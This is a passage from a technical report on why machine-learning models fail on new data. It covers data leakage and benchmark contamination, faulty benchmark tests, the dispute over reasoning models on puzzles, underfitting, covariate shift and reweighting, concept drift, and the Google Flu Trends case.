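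The model had overfitted to the quirks of a few individuals, and the leak only hid the overfitting. When the same people appear in the training and test sets, test error is close to training error, so most of the generalisation gap doesn't show until the model is tested on new patients.

A subtler leak occurs when researchers use the whole data set to choose which measurements to give the model. If they rank hundreds of candidates by how well each separates patients from healthy people, and only then set aside test cases, the test labels have influenced the model. In a version with one case per person, this mistake alone raised measured accuracy by about 9 points on average.

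*Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a 2026 study of brain-tumour scans, gives unusually direct evidence that leaks inflate test accuracy. It trained the same models on the same images under a leaky split and a clean one. In the main comparison, accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower under the clean split. The drop was largest for images that had a copy in the leaky training data, smaller for images that shared only a patient with it, and about zero on average for 750 images with neither. The study's first version estimated the effect of leakage at under half a point because it compared leaked images with clean ones from different sources, which also differed in difficulty.

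Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The list covers only known cases, so it doesn't show how common leakage is. The share of papers affected varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

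Some of these errors changed a paper's conclusion. Four papers on predicting civil war reported that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks, the complex models did not do substantially better in any of the four. In one paper, the inputs included stand-ins for the outcome.

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly enough to include studies whose test cases came from a different population than the one the paper made claims about. That problem is a distribution gap in this report's terms. The test could not reveal it, and keeping training and test data apart would not fix it.

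### Benchmarks in the training data of language models

In language models, leakage is usually called contamination. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmark questions appear. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways contamination can happen. The training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Later training on questions and answers may include similar items, and some developers deliberately add test questions to raise their models' scores. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases and translations.

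*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that the developers of GPT-3 flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks for overlap with the training data in 2020, and that a 2023 audit of Llama 2 found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Measuring overlap does not show how much it raised a model's score, so in 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems in the style of the popular GSM8k benchmark. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

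*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination raised the scores of 47 publicly released models by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their order, and that the rare exceptions were detectable. The paper had first tested its method on 74 models whose contamination was known. Some had trained on the original test questions, some on paraphrases, and some, as a control, only on the legitimate training questions. As with ImageNet, the ranking is more reliable than the scores, so it can be used to choose between two models but not to decide whether either is accurate enough to use.

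One remedy is to test models on text written after their training data ended. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models compress newly published text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. Using new text rules out ordinary contamination, but a model that does worse on it than on older text may do so either because it has no memorised passages to draw on or because the subjects and vocabulary have changed.

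### Tests that reject correct answers

Sometimes a model fails a problem because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems in which a model must repair software and automated tests check the repair. By early 2026, the best scores had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that models were nearing a limit. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working repairs.

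In one case, the tests came from a repair that had fixed three faults, but the task description mentioned only one. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair for some problems. Faulty tests lower the score of a model that solves the problem as described, while contamination raises the score of one that remembers the original repair, which passes even an unfair test. A score near 80% was therefore a poor measure of a model's skill.

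### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Worries about contamination helped start a dispute over puzzle tests for reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reported that these models did worse on a 2025 US maths contest than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025. The models may therefore have seen the older problems in training. Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles instead because they could set the difficulty exactly and check every move by computer.

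In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The models solved small puzzles but almost none beyond a certain size. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and mostly collapsed at three actor-agent pairs in River Crossing. Near these sizes, the models wrote less working, although they had room for more. Including the solution method in the question did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

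Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were mostly at fault. The clearest error was in River Crossing, where every model was bound to fail the puzzles with six or more pairs because they can't be solved with a boat that holds three. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles but kept their conclusion, because the models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

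Lawsen also blamed the limit on answer length. Models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and the experiments allowed up to 64,000. At about ten tokens per move, a complete solution fits for 12 disks but not for 13, and the revised paper dropped puzzles with more than 12. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and argues that the models stopped before they had to, citing one that wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short.

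This explains some failures, but it does not fit well with where the models went wrong. According to Shojaee and colleagues, the first error with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255. A small, constant risk of error at each move does not explain the pattern either. If that risk usually led to an error by move 40, about half of all five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, should have failed too. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models, solved five disks almost perfectly. Something about the larger puzzle made individual moves harder to get right.

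Lawsen's remaining argument is about what the test should measure. In a small trial, several models nearly always succeeded when Lawsen asked them for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves over hundreds of moves, which is what Shojaee and colleagues wanted to test. They compare their test to a maths exam that requires students to integrate by hand even though software could do it. Lawsen's test is more useful to someone who only needs the puzzle solved, while Apple's is better for finding out whether a model can follow a long procedure reliably.

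Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks upward, so answer length was not the main obstacle. This supports the original finding for models of that period, but neither study can show that the barrier is fundamental, because all the models in the dispute date from the first half of 2025.

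The results for River Crossing were different. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because four seats let one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The model did worst on a much smaller puzzle, with five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine exists.

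## Underfitting: missing a pattern that was there to learn

An underfitted model misses a regularity in the source data that a better model could have learned. Shalizi draws 20 inputs x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and sets each outcome to 7x² − 0.5x plus noise with a variance of 1. The best possible straight line for this source has a mean squared error of 99. Noise accounts for 1 of the 99, and the other 98 comes from the curve, which no line can follow. The right quadratic has an error of 1. More data would not bring the line's error below 99, because even an unlimited sample leads to the same line.

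### How models come to underfit

In Shalizi's example the family of rules is too simple, but a rich family can also underfit if it lacks an input. Suppose the outcome is 2x + 3z plus noise, where x and z are independent and each has a variance of 1. Leaving out z adds 9 to the mean squared error, however flexibly the model uses x. The model underfits if the data set includes z and the analyst left it out. If nobody recorded z, no model could have learned its effect from those data, so the extra error counts as noise.

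A penalty on complexity can also cause underfitting. In the running example, where the outcome is the square of an input between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and an error of 0.0056. Adding a penalty of 1/12 times the squared slope to the average loss lowers the best slope to 1/2 and raises the error to 0.026. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) note in *Models as Approximations — Part II* that analysts usually expect such penalties to shrink to zero as the sample grows. If the penalty stays fixed instead, the slope remains 1/2 even with unlimited data.

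Stopping training early has much the same effect as the penalty. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Suppose inputs are measured from their average, and gradient descent starts from a flat line at the average outcome with a step size of 1. Each step then moves the slope a sixth of the remaining distance to its best value. After four steps the slope is only 0.52, and the error is 0.025, close to that of the penalised line.

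Training can also get stuck. Suppose a program stores the slope as a product of two parameters, u × v, and starts both at zero. Changing either one alone leaves the slope at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves, even though other values of u and v would give the right slope. More training would fix the line that stopped after four steps, but it would not fix this one or make a straight line fit a parabola.

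### Missed pattern or noise?

A high training error does not show that a model underfits. A line fitted to the noise-free squares has a training error of 0.0056, but so does a good quadratic fitted to a large sample whose outcomes have a noise variance of 0.0056. Only the line can be improved. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) split the gap between a best-fitting line and an actual outcome into two parts. The "nonlinearity" is the distance from the line to the true average outcome at that input, and the noise is the distance from that average to the actual outcome. The line's error is the sum of their average squares, so the error alone does not show how much comes from each.

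Repeated inputs can help separate noise from a missed pattern. When two cases have the same input, that input can't explain any difference between their outcomes, so the difference counts as noise, and its average square is twice the noise variance. If the model's average squared error is well above the noise variance, the model is missing something. Plotting the errors against the input also helps, because noise averages out at each input and a missed pattern does not. In the running example, the line is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle.

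Neither check would reveal the missing input z. Cases with the same x differ in z, so the effect of z looks like noise until somebody adds z to the model.

### Why underfitting escapes notice

An underfitted model may have no generalisation gap. The line in the running example, fitted to unlimited data, has an error of 0.0056 on both training data and fresh source data. The outcomes have a variance of 4/45, or 0.089, and the line accounts for 15/16 of it, about 94%, so few analysts would look for a problem.

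Buja and colleagues point out that a wrong model is harder to detect when the inputs cover a narrow range, because almost any smooth curve looks straight close up. If the true pattern is the square of the input, the best straight line over a range of width h has an error of h⁴/180, so halving the range divides the error by 16. Noise also makes the curve harder to detect. With a noise variance of 0.1, an analyst would need roughly 140 cases between 0 and 1 for an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard test at the 5% level.

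A small average error can also hide large errors in a few cases. Suppose that 99% of the source inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the other 1% between 1 and 2. The best line for this source has an average error of 0.007 on the common inputs and 1.05 on the rare ones. The overall average is only 0.017, but the rare 1% of cases account for about 60% of the total error. If people later use the line on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, the rare inputs become half of all cases and the average error rises to 0.53, about 30 times higher. Testing on data from the source would correctly measure the average error as 0.017, but it wouldn't reveal this risk unless somebody looked at the rare cases separately.

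*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same danger in models that predict a patient's condition from medical measurements, where an over-constrained model may fit well only in some regions of the input space.

### The straight line on a new range

In the original running example, every source input lies between 0 and 1, and every later input lies between 1 and 2. The slope of the best line is the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line also passes through the average input, 1/2, and the average outcome, 1/3, so its equation is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180 between 0 and 1. Between 1 and 2, the error is 241/180, or about 1.339, which is 241 times as large. At an input of 2, the line predicts 1.83, but the outcome is 4.

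The old line was not overfitted, and a straight line can also fit the new inputs well. The line y = 3x − 13/6 has an error of only 1/180 between 1 and 2, the same as the old line had on the old range. So 1/180 of the 241/180 error is unavoidable with a straight line, and the other 240/180 comes from using the line that fit the old inputs.

A quadratic fitted to the same source data recovers y = x² exactly and has no error on either range. Keeping the line but returning to inputs between 0 and 1 also removes the failure, apart from the original error of 0.0056. The underfitting and the shift therefore cause the failure together. Dividing the error into parts can mislead here because it attributes the whole increase to the distribution gap, which suggests that only different inputs could fix it. In practice, the modeller usually controls the family of rules and not the inputs that arrive. The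 quadratic still relies on the outcome being the square of the input above 1, which no source case can confirm.

### Why a correct model tolerates new inputs

The example illustrates a general result about covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not. Statisticians call a family of models correctly specified if it contains the true relation, and misspecified if it doesn't. The true relation gives the best prediction at every input, so it is best on average for any mix of inputs. In a misspecified family, fitting some inputs better means fitting others worse, so the best model depends on how common each input is.

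Building on this, Buja and colleagues call a fitted quantity, such as a slope, well specified if its value in the whole population does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. This suggests fitting the model to different parts of the source data and comparing the coefficients, which requires no data from the target. In the running example, a line has a slope of 0.5 when fitted to the lower half of the source inputs and 1.5 when fitted to the upper half, while a quadratic has the same coefficients in both halves. With noisy data, the coefficients would also differ by chance, so the analyst would have to compare the difference with its margin of error.

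The same dependence can create false disagreements between studies. Two teams that fit the same kind of line to the same curved relation can report different slopes because, for example, one studied younger people than the other. According to Buja and colleagues, this may explain some of the differences between studies in meta-analyses.

Besides a correctly specified model, we need source data that determine all the parameters. Feng and Tian (2024) list this as a second condition in *Lecture 3*, course slides on learning under covariate shift. If every source input in the running example were 0 or 1, x and x² would always be equal, and more such data would not help distinguish a line from a parabola. When both conditions hold, the estimated parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows, and the extra error on the target shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

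### Reweighting and its cost

When the family is misspecified, an analyst can still look for the rule in it that best suits the target. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed how to find it using source data. The method weights each source case by the density of its input in the target divided by the density in the source, so inputs that are common in the target but rare in the source count for more. The weighted average loss on the source then equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the target. Estimating the weights requires inputs from the target but no outcomes.

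In the example where 1% of the inputs are rare, suppose the target inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each rare case then gets a weight of 50 and each common one about 0.5. With unlimited data, the weighted fit is y = 2x − 2/3, and weighting reduces the error on the target from 0.53 to 0.089.

With limited data, large weights make the fit unstable. Among 1,000 source cases, only about ten are rare, and those ten carry half of the total weight, so noise in a few outcomes can move the whole line. To reduce this instability, Shimodaira made the weights less unequal by raising them to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the ordinary fit and 1 the full correction. The last column of the table shows how many equally weighted cases the sample is equivalent to, using a common rule of thumb, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

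| Power | Weight of a rare case relative to a common one | Error of the line on the target, unlimited data | What 1,000 cases are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.53 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 0.17 | 600 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.089 | 40 |

Here a power of one half gives about four fifths of the improvement with a small part of the drawback. The best power varies from problem to problem. Shimodaira chose it with a formula that estimates the expected loss. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a later alternative, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. This version is weighted because ordinary cross-validation would estimate the error on the source. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) instead fit the model with several powers and average the results, using the data to decide how much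 each fit should count. In their simulations and on one real data set, this often predicted better than methods that choose one power.

Shimodaira's correction fails in the original running example because the target produces no inputs below 1, so every source case would get a weight of zero. An analyst could still give more weight to the source inputs closest to the new range. Using only the upper half of the source inputs gives a line with a slope of 1.5, which lowers the error between 1 and 2 from 1.339 to 0.58. But even if nearly all the weight goes to inputs just below 1, the error stays at about 0.2, 36 times the error of the best line for the new range.

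### When weighting does more harm than good

Shimodaira also proved that for a correctly specified model, the ordinary unweighted fit is best in large samples. Weighting such a model corrects no error and makes its parameters less precise. Suppose the outcomes in the example with 1% of rare inputs have noise with variance s, and a quadratic is fitted to n cases. In large samples, the fit's extra error on new source cases is 3s/n, or s/n for each parameter. On the target, about which the source data are less informative, the extra error is about 38s/n without weights and about 76s/n with them.

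Shimodaira compared the unweighted fit only with weighted ones. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, under fairly general conditions and with a large enough sample, no method can beat the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Their result covers maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable and matches least squares when the noise is normal. It holds even when the density ratio has no upper limit. For linear regression with ten inputs, moving the target's average input ten standard deviations from the source's multiplies the extra error by about 11, so the analyst needs about 11 times as many cases for the same precision.

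Ge and colleagues argue that the result matters in practice because modern models are so large that they can nearly always express something close to the true relation. Some evidence supports this. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, cite experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a neural network early in training but made less and less difference once it had separated the classes.

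But a flexible family can be misspecified too. A family of smooth curves, for instance, does not contain a relation with a sudden jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, which fits flexible curves and penalises rough ones. They found that when the true relation lies outside the family, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the source, and only the weighted fit converges to the best one for the target.

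Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that least squares can turn a small misspecification into a large error on the target, even with unlimited data. Their argument needs only two candidate rules. Suppose one is wrong by 0.05 at every input, and the other is exactly right on 99% of source inputs and wrong by 0.49 on the remaining 1%. Their mean squared errors on the source are 0.0025 and 0.0024, so least squares picks the second. If the target consists entirely of the rare inputs, the second rule's mean squared error is 0.24, almost 100 times the first rule's.

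Amortila and colleagues propose a method that needs no information about the target. It compares rules in pairs, counting only the training cases on which the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold, and picks the rule whose worst result in these comparisons is best. With a threshold of 0.15, the comparison above leaves out the common inputs, where the rules differ by only 0.05, and the first rule wins on the rare ones. The guarantee is limited by the best rule in the family, judged by its largest error at any input. Over the range from 0 to 2, every straight line misses x² by at least 0.5 at some input, so an analyst limited to lines would gain little from the method and do better to add the squared term.

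## Distribution shift: when the mix of cases or the underlying relation changes

The straight line in the last section failed because the inputs moved to a new range, although the outcome was still the square of the input. The relation between input and outcome can also change, and then a model that matched the old relation perfectly will be wrong even about inputs that appeared many times in its training data.

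### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The probability of a case, meaning an input x together with an outcome y, is a product of two factors, and there are two ways to write it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

P(x) is the probability of the input x, and P(y | x) is the probability of the outcome y among cases with that input. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Suppose a website predicts rents from floor area, and a developer finishes several blocks of large flats. The site has to price more large flats than before, but a flat of any given size still rents for the same amount. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. If rents rise by a fifth over the next few years, the same flat rents for more and the old model underprices it.

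In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. During an epidemic more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. When 5% of all patients have flu, about 30% of those with a fever have it. When 30% of all patients have flu, about 77% of those with a fever have it. Label shift therefore usually changes P(y | x) as well, and on a strict reading it is a kind of concept drift. It has its own name partly because it is easy to correct. The fever rates of 80% and 10% still hold, so a doctor who knows the new share of flu patients can adjust every prediction. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022), a broad survey, cites work on simpler models which found that much of the damage from gradual drift comes from changes in how common each class is, and that adjusting the classification thresholds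 can largely undo it.

Authors use "concept drift" in different senses. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, note that some papers use it for any distribution shift, but they reserve "concept shift" for a change in P(y | x). Rohlfs uses "concept drift" for gradual changes that may go unnoticed. Rohlfs counts rotated photographs as an example but grants that people might label them exactly as before, which would make this covariate shift under the definitions above.

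Even with fixed definitions, the same change can count as covariate shift or concept drift, depending on which variables the analyst recorded. In the earlier example, the outcome is 2x + 3z plus noise, where x and z are independent with a variance of 1. Suppose both average 0, and then the average of z rises to 1 while nothing else changes. An analyst who recorded both inputs sees covariate shift, and a model that uses both is still exactly right. An analyst who recorded only x sees concept drift, because outcomes rise by 3 on average at every value of x. The best model for that analyst had been 2x, and its mean squared error on top of the noise rises from 9 to 18.

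### The running example with a new rule

Suppose the inputs in the running example stay between 0 and 1, but the outcome changes from x² to x² + 1. The quadratic fitted to the old data, y = x², is now too low by 1 in every case, so its mean squared error is 1. Its training error and generalisation gap are both zero, so the whole error is distribution gap. The straight line fitted to the old data, y = x − 1/6, has an error of 1.0056, so choosing the right family of models made almost no difference.

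The old data would have looked the same whether or not the rule was about to change, so any fitting method would have produced the same model either way. An analyst who knew that the outcome might rise by 1 could have hedged by predicting x² + 1/2. That would limit the error to 1/4 if the rule changed, but would also cause an error of 1/4 if it didn't. No model can guarantee a smaller error across both cases.

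The inputs are as evenly spread between 0 and 1 as before, so monitoring them would not reveal the problem either. A single new outcome would, because an input of 0.5 now gives 1.25 instead of 0.25. With noisy data it would take more outcomes, and in practice they often arrive late. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan defaults. Rohlfs also cites a review warning that drift detectors based on accuracy tend to raise false alarms, because accuracy also falls when the incoming data are faulty, and changing the model does not fix faulty data.

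### Is concept drift a form of underfitting?

A trained model's parameters are fixed, so the model does not respond when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Rohlfs argues that the model is then "underfit with respect to this change", and compares it to some ants and birds. Evolution has fixed their parenting behaviour, so other species can trick them into raising young that are not their own.

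This stretches the meaning of "underfitting" considerably. Earlier in the survey, Rohlfs describes underfitted models as too simple, with high errors on both training and test data. The quadratic in the running example had no error on either. If drift counts as underfitting, the quadratic became underfitted the day the rule changed, even though its parameters stayed the same, and nobody examining it the day before could have found the fault.

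Mistaking a changed relation for underfitting can lead an analyst to the wrong remedy. The usual remedy for underfitting is a richer family of models, but if the relation changes from y = x² to y = x² + 1, a cubic or a large neural network that fitted the old data perfectly would also be wrong by 1. The analyst needs new data and must keep the old data from outweighing them. Suppose outcomes have a noise variance of 1 and the analyst has 900 cases from before the change and 100 from after it. A quadratic fitted to all 1,000 learns roughly y = x² + 0.1, which adds a squared error of about 0.81 to the noise. A quadratic fitted to only the latest 100 adds about 0.03, so discarding 90% of the data improves predictions here, though it would not normally fix underfitting.

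Still, Rohlfs's argument applies when the change had already begun in the training data. If half of the training outcomes followed the old rule and half the new one, the best model that ignored the date would predict x² + 1/2 and have an error of 1/4. A model with the date as an input would have no error. The first model misses a regularity in the training data, so it is underfitted in the ordinary sense. One can also apply the argument to the whole system, including the people who decide when to refit the model. A system that never refits the model is too rigid to follow later changes, even if the model was right when they installed it.

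### When more training data makes predictions worse

More data from the source normally helps, or at least does no harm, if the fitting method is well tuned. Nguyen and colleagues show that it can do harm under concept shift. They study ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. They set the penalty to the value that works best on the source, which rules out double descent as an explanation. Their models are also correctly specified, so the harm does not come from using the wrong family of models.

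In the simplest version, the inputs are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With no data, the penalty holds every coefficient at zero and the model always predicts 0. With unlimited data, it learns the old coefficients exactly. The table shows the error on the target, excluding noise, for a model with one input whose old coefficient was 1.

| New coefficient | Error with no data | Error with unlimited data |
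|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

With many inputs, the effect of source data depends on the sum of the products of each old coefficient and its new counterpart, divided by the sum of the squared old coefficients. More source data helps if this ratio is above one half, and any source data hurts if it is below. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for the limit in which the numbers of inputs and cases are both very large. In that limit, the error steadily rises or falls as data are added, and the amount of noise affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

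A change in the underlying relation can look like overfitting, but it is a different problem. The shift affects only the bias of the predictions, not their variance. The model does worse because it has learned the old relation more accurately. A stronger penalty would still often help, as it does against overfitting. If the fitted coefficient is 1 and the new one is 0.2, shrinking the fitted coefficient to 0.2 removes the error completely. Better performance on new data from a more heavily penalised model therefore does not show that the original model had overfitted.

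When some inputs vary more than others, the effect of adding training data can reverse as the dataset grows. A model learns the effects of high-variance inputs first. If the relation has changed only for low-variance inputs, the error on the target can fall at first, then rise as the model starts to learn the outdated effects of those inputs. If the relation has changed for high-variance inputs, the error can rise first and fall later.

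Nguyen and colleagues found the same behaviour in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained small transformers to work out a linear relation from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. When the relation for the new input differed enough from the one in the examples, longer prompts gave worse answers, and the errors closely matched the theory. They also trained classifiers on up to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing, then scrambled some components of the test images so that those components no longer carried information about the label. When few components were intact, the classifiers trained on more images were less accurate.

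These results depend on what the model predicts when it has no data. Predicting 0 works well when the old effects have mostly vanished, but poorly in the running example. After the outcome rises by 1, always predicting 0 has an error of 1.87, compared with 1 for the old quadratic, so the old data are still useful there even though they are out of date.

### Labels that stand in for something else

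Researchers often can't observe the outcome of interest, so they train on a substitute label. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, call a change in the relation between the inputs and this label "supervision drift". Distinguishing it from ordinary concept drift is useful because the label can stop tracking the outcome even if the outcome still depends on the inputs as before.

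Their test case is an experiment with a gene-editing tool that cuts RNA, the molecule that carries instructions copied from genes. Each of about 252,000 RNA transcripts is a case, and the inputs describe how abundant it was in a sample of cells. They had no direct measure of the tool's effect, so the label is the change in a transcript's abundance between day 2 and day 7 in one human cell line. A linear model trained and tested on day 2 data from that line explained 36% of the variance in the labels. A model trained on a second cell line explained 33% when tested on the first. But when Shoeibi and colleagues trained on day 2 inputs and tested on day 7 inputs, the model did worse than always predicting the average label. More flexible models also failed. They conclude that the relation between inputs and labels holds when the cell line changes but not over time.

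The way the label was built weakens that conclusion. The label is the day 7 value minus the day 2 value, so a transcript that happened to measure high on day 2 will tend to have a low label for that reason alone. The day 7 value is added rather than subtracted, so its relation to the label would differ from the day 2 value's even if nothing biological had changed.

As a check, Shoeibi and colleagues recomputed the labels using separate sets of transcripts for building the label and for testing. Their figures do not support their claim that the pattern stayed the same. The linear model then explained only 5% of the variance within the original setting. Its score was −0.23 across cell lines and 0.01 across time, where 0 means no better than predicting the average. The change of cell line now lowered the score more than the change of day did. The risk they define is real, but this experiment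 is weak evidence of it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu activity from web searches, a week or more ahead of official figures. Its developers took 50 million common searches and looked for those whose weekly frequency best tracked the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness, as reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They combined the best 45 into a linear model.

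Choosing from 50 million searches risks overfitting. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) point out that the developers had only 1,152 data points to match, so some searches were bound to fit by chance. The developers had removed some clearly unrelated searches by hand, such as those about high school basketball, which is also played in winter, but Lazer and colleagues still call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector".

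*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports that the developers kept one flu season out of the fitting and that the model tracked it about as well as the others. Cook and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had not overfitted. The test was a fair check for accidents that differ from one winter to the next, but it could not show whether the model was detecting flu or winter, because the season kept out was also a winter one.

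The difference showed in the spring of 2009, when a new strain of flu, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual season. The model's correlation with the CDC figures, about 0.91 until then, fell to 0.29 in the first wave. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) estimates that the model registered only about 3% of the extra illness nationally. Complications of flu, such as pneumonia, accounted for 42% of the model's search volume, antibiotics for 12% and flu symptoms for only 8%. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the CDC figures closely, but searches for "symptoms of pneumonia" did not.

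This seems to have happened because the developers had selected searches that accompanied flu in winter, many of them only indirectly related to it, and people's searches then changed during an unusual outbreak. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer. The CDC figures used as labels were only a proxy for the true level of flu, and the researchers add that these figures may have shifted too, because mildly ill people went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks.

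In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 searches, most of them directly about flu, and included data from the pandemic. The new model worked well for a while but then erred in the opposite direction. Lazer and colleagues found that it overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of doctor's visits, while the CDC figure was 6.1%.

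Olson and colleagues found that the estimates for 2012–13 still rose and fell with the CDC figures, accounting for 90% of their week-to-week variation, but overstated the season's extra illness by a factor of 2.7. The model got the timing about right but the scale wrong, as one would expect if each real case of flu now came with more searches than before. If it had mainly fitted noise, its errors should have been erratic.

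Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search service are a likely reason for the overestimates. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. Lazer and colleagues accept that alarming news coverage, the other popular explanation, may have contributed in 2012–13 by sending healthy people to Google, but it cannot account for two years of overestimates, and earlier flu scares had not caused similar errors.

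The evidence that drift contributed to the later failure is therefore better than the evidence that overfitting did, but it is still circumstantial. Google never published the search terms, and Olson and colleagues say that this makes the causes hard to identify. Whether a change counts as "concept drift" also depends on which variables are recorded. If the model had included how often Google itself prompted people to search for flu, part of the drift might have been an ordinary change in an input.

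Google could have reduced the errors without knowing their cause. Lazer and colleagues showed that projecting forward from three-week-old CDC data gave better estimates than Flu Trends, and that combining the two was better still. Google closed the service in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that one season had hurt the service's reputation too much. The mean squared error in 2012–13 was more than ten times that of any other season they studied. They corrected each week's estimate with a second model, which used the estimates and CDC figures from the preceding weeks. This reduced the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The 80% reduction suggests that most of that season's error was persistent enough to predict, which fits a lasting change of scale better than random noise.

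Overfitting remains a concern for models that predict flu from search volumes. Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from pandemics*, grouped 42 flu-related searches by how their volumes moved during the 2009 pandemic, to separate searches by people who were ill from those driven by fear or news. They then fitted models to the flu seasons after the pandemic. A selected group of searches gave better and more stable predictions than all 42, with less overfitting. This supports the early criticism that Flu Trends chose its searches too indiscriminately, although Mesquita and colleagues did not have Google's original terms to test.

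### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, developed a model that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from their medical record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

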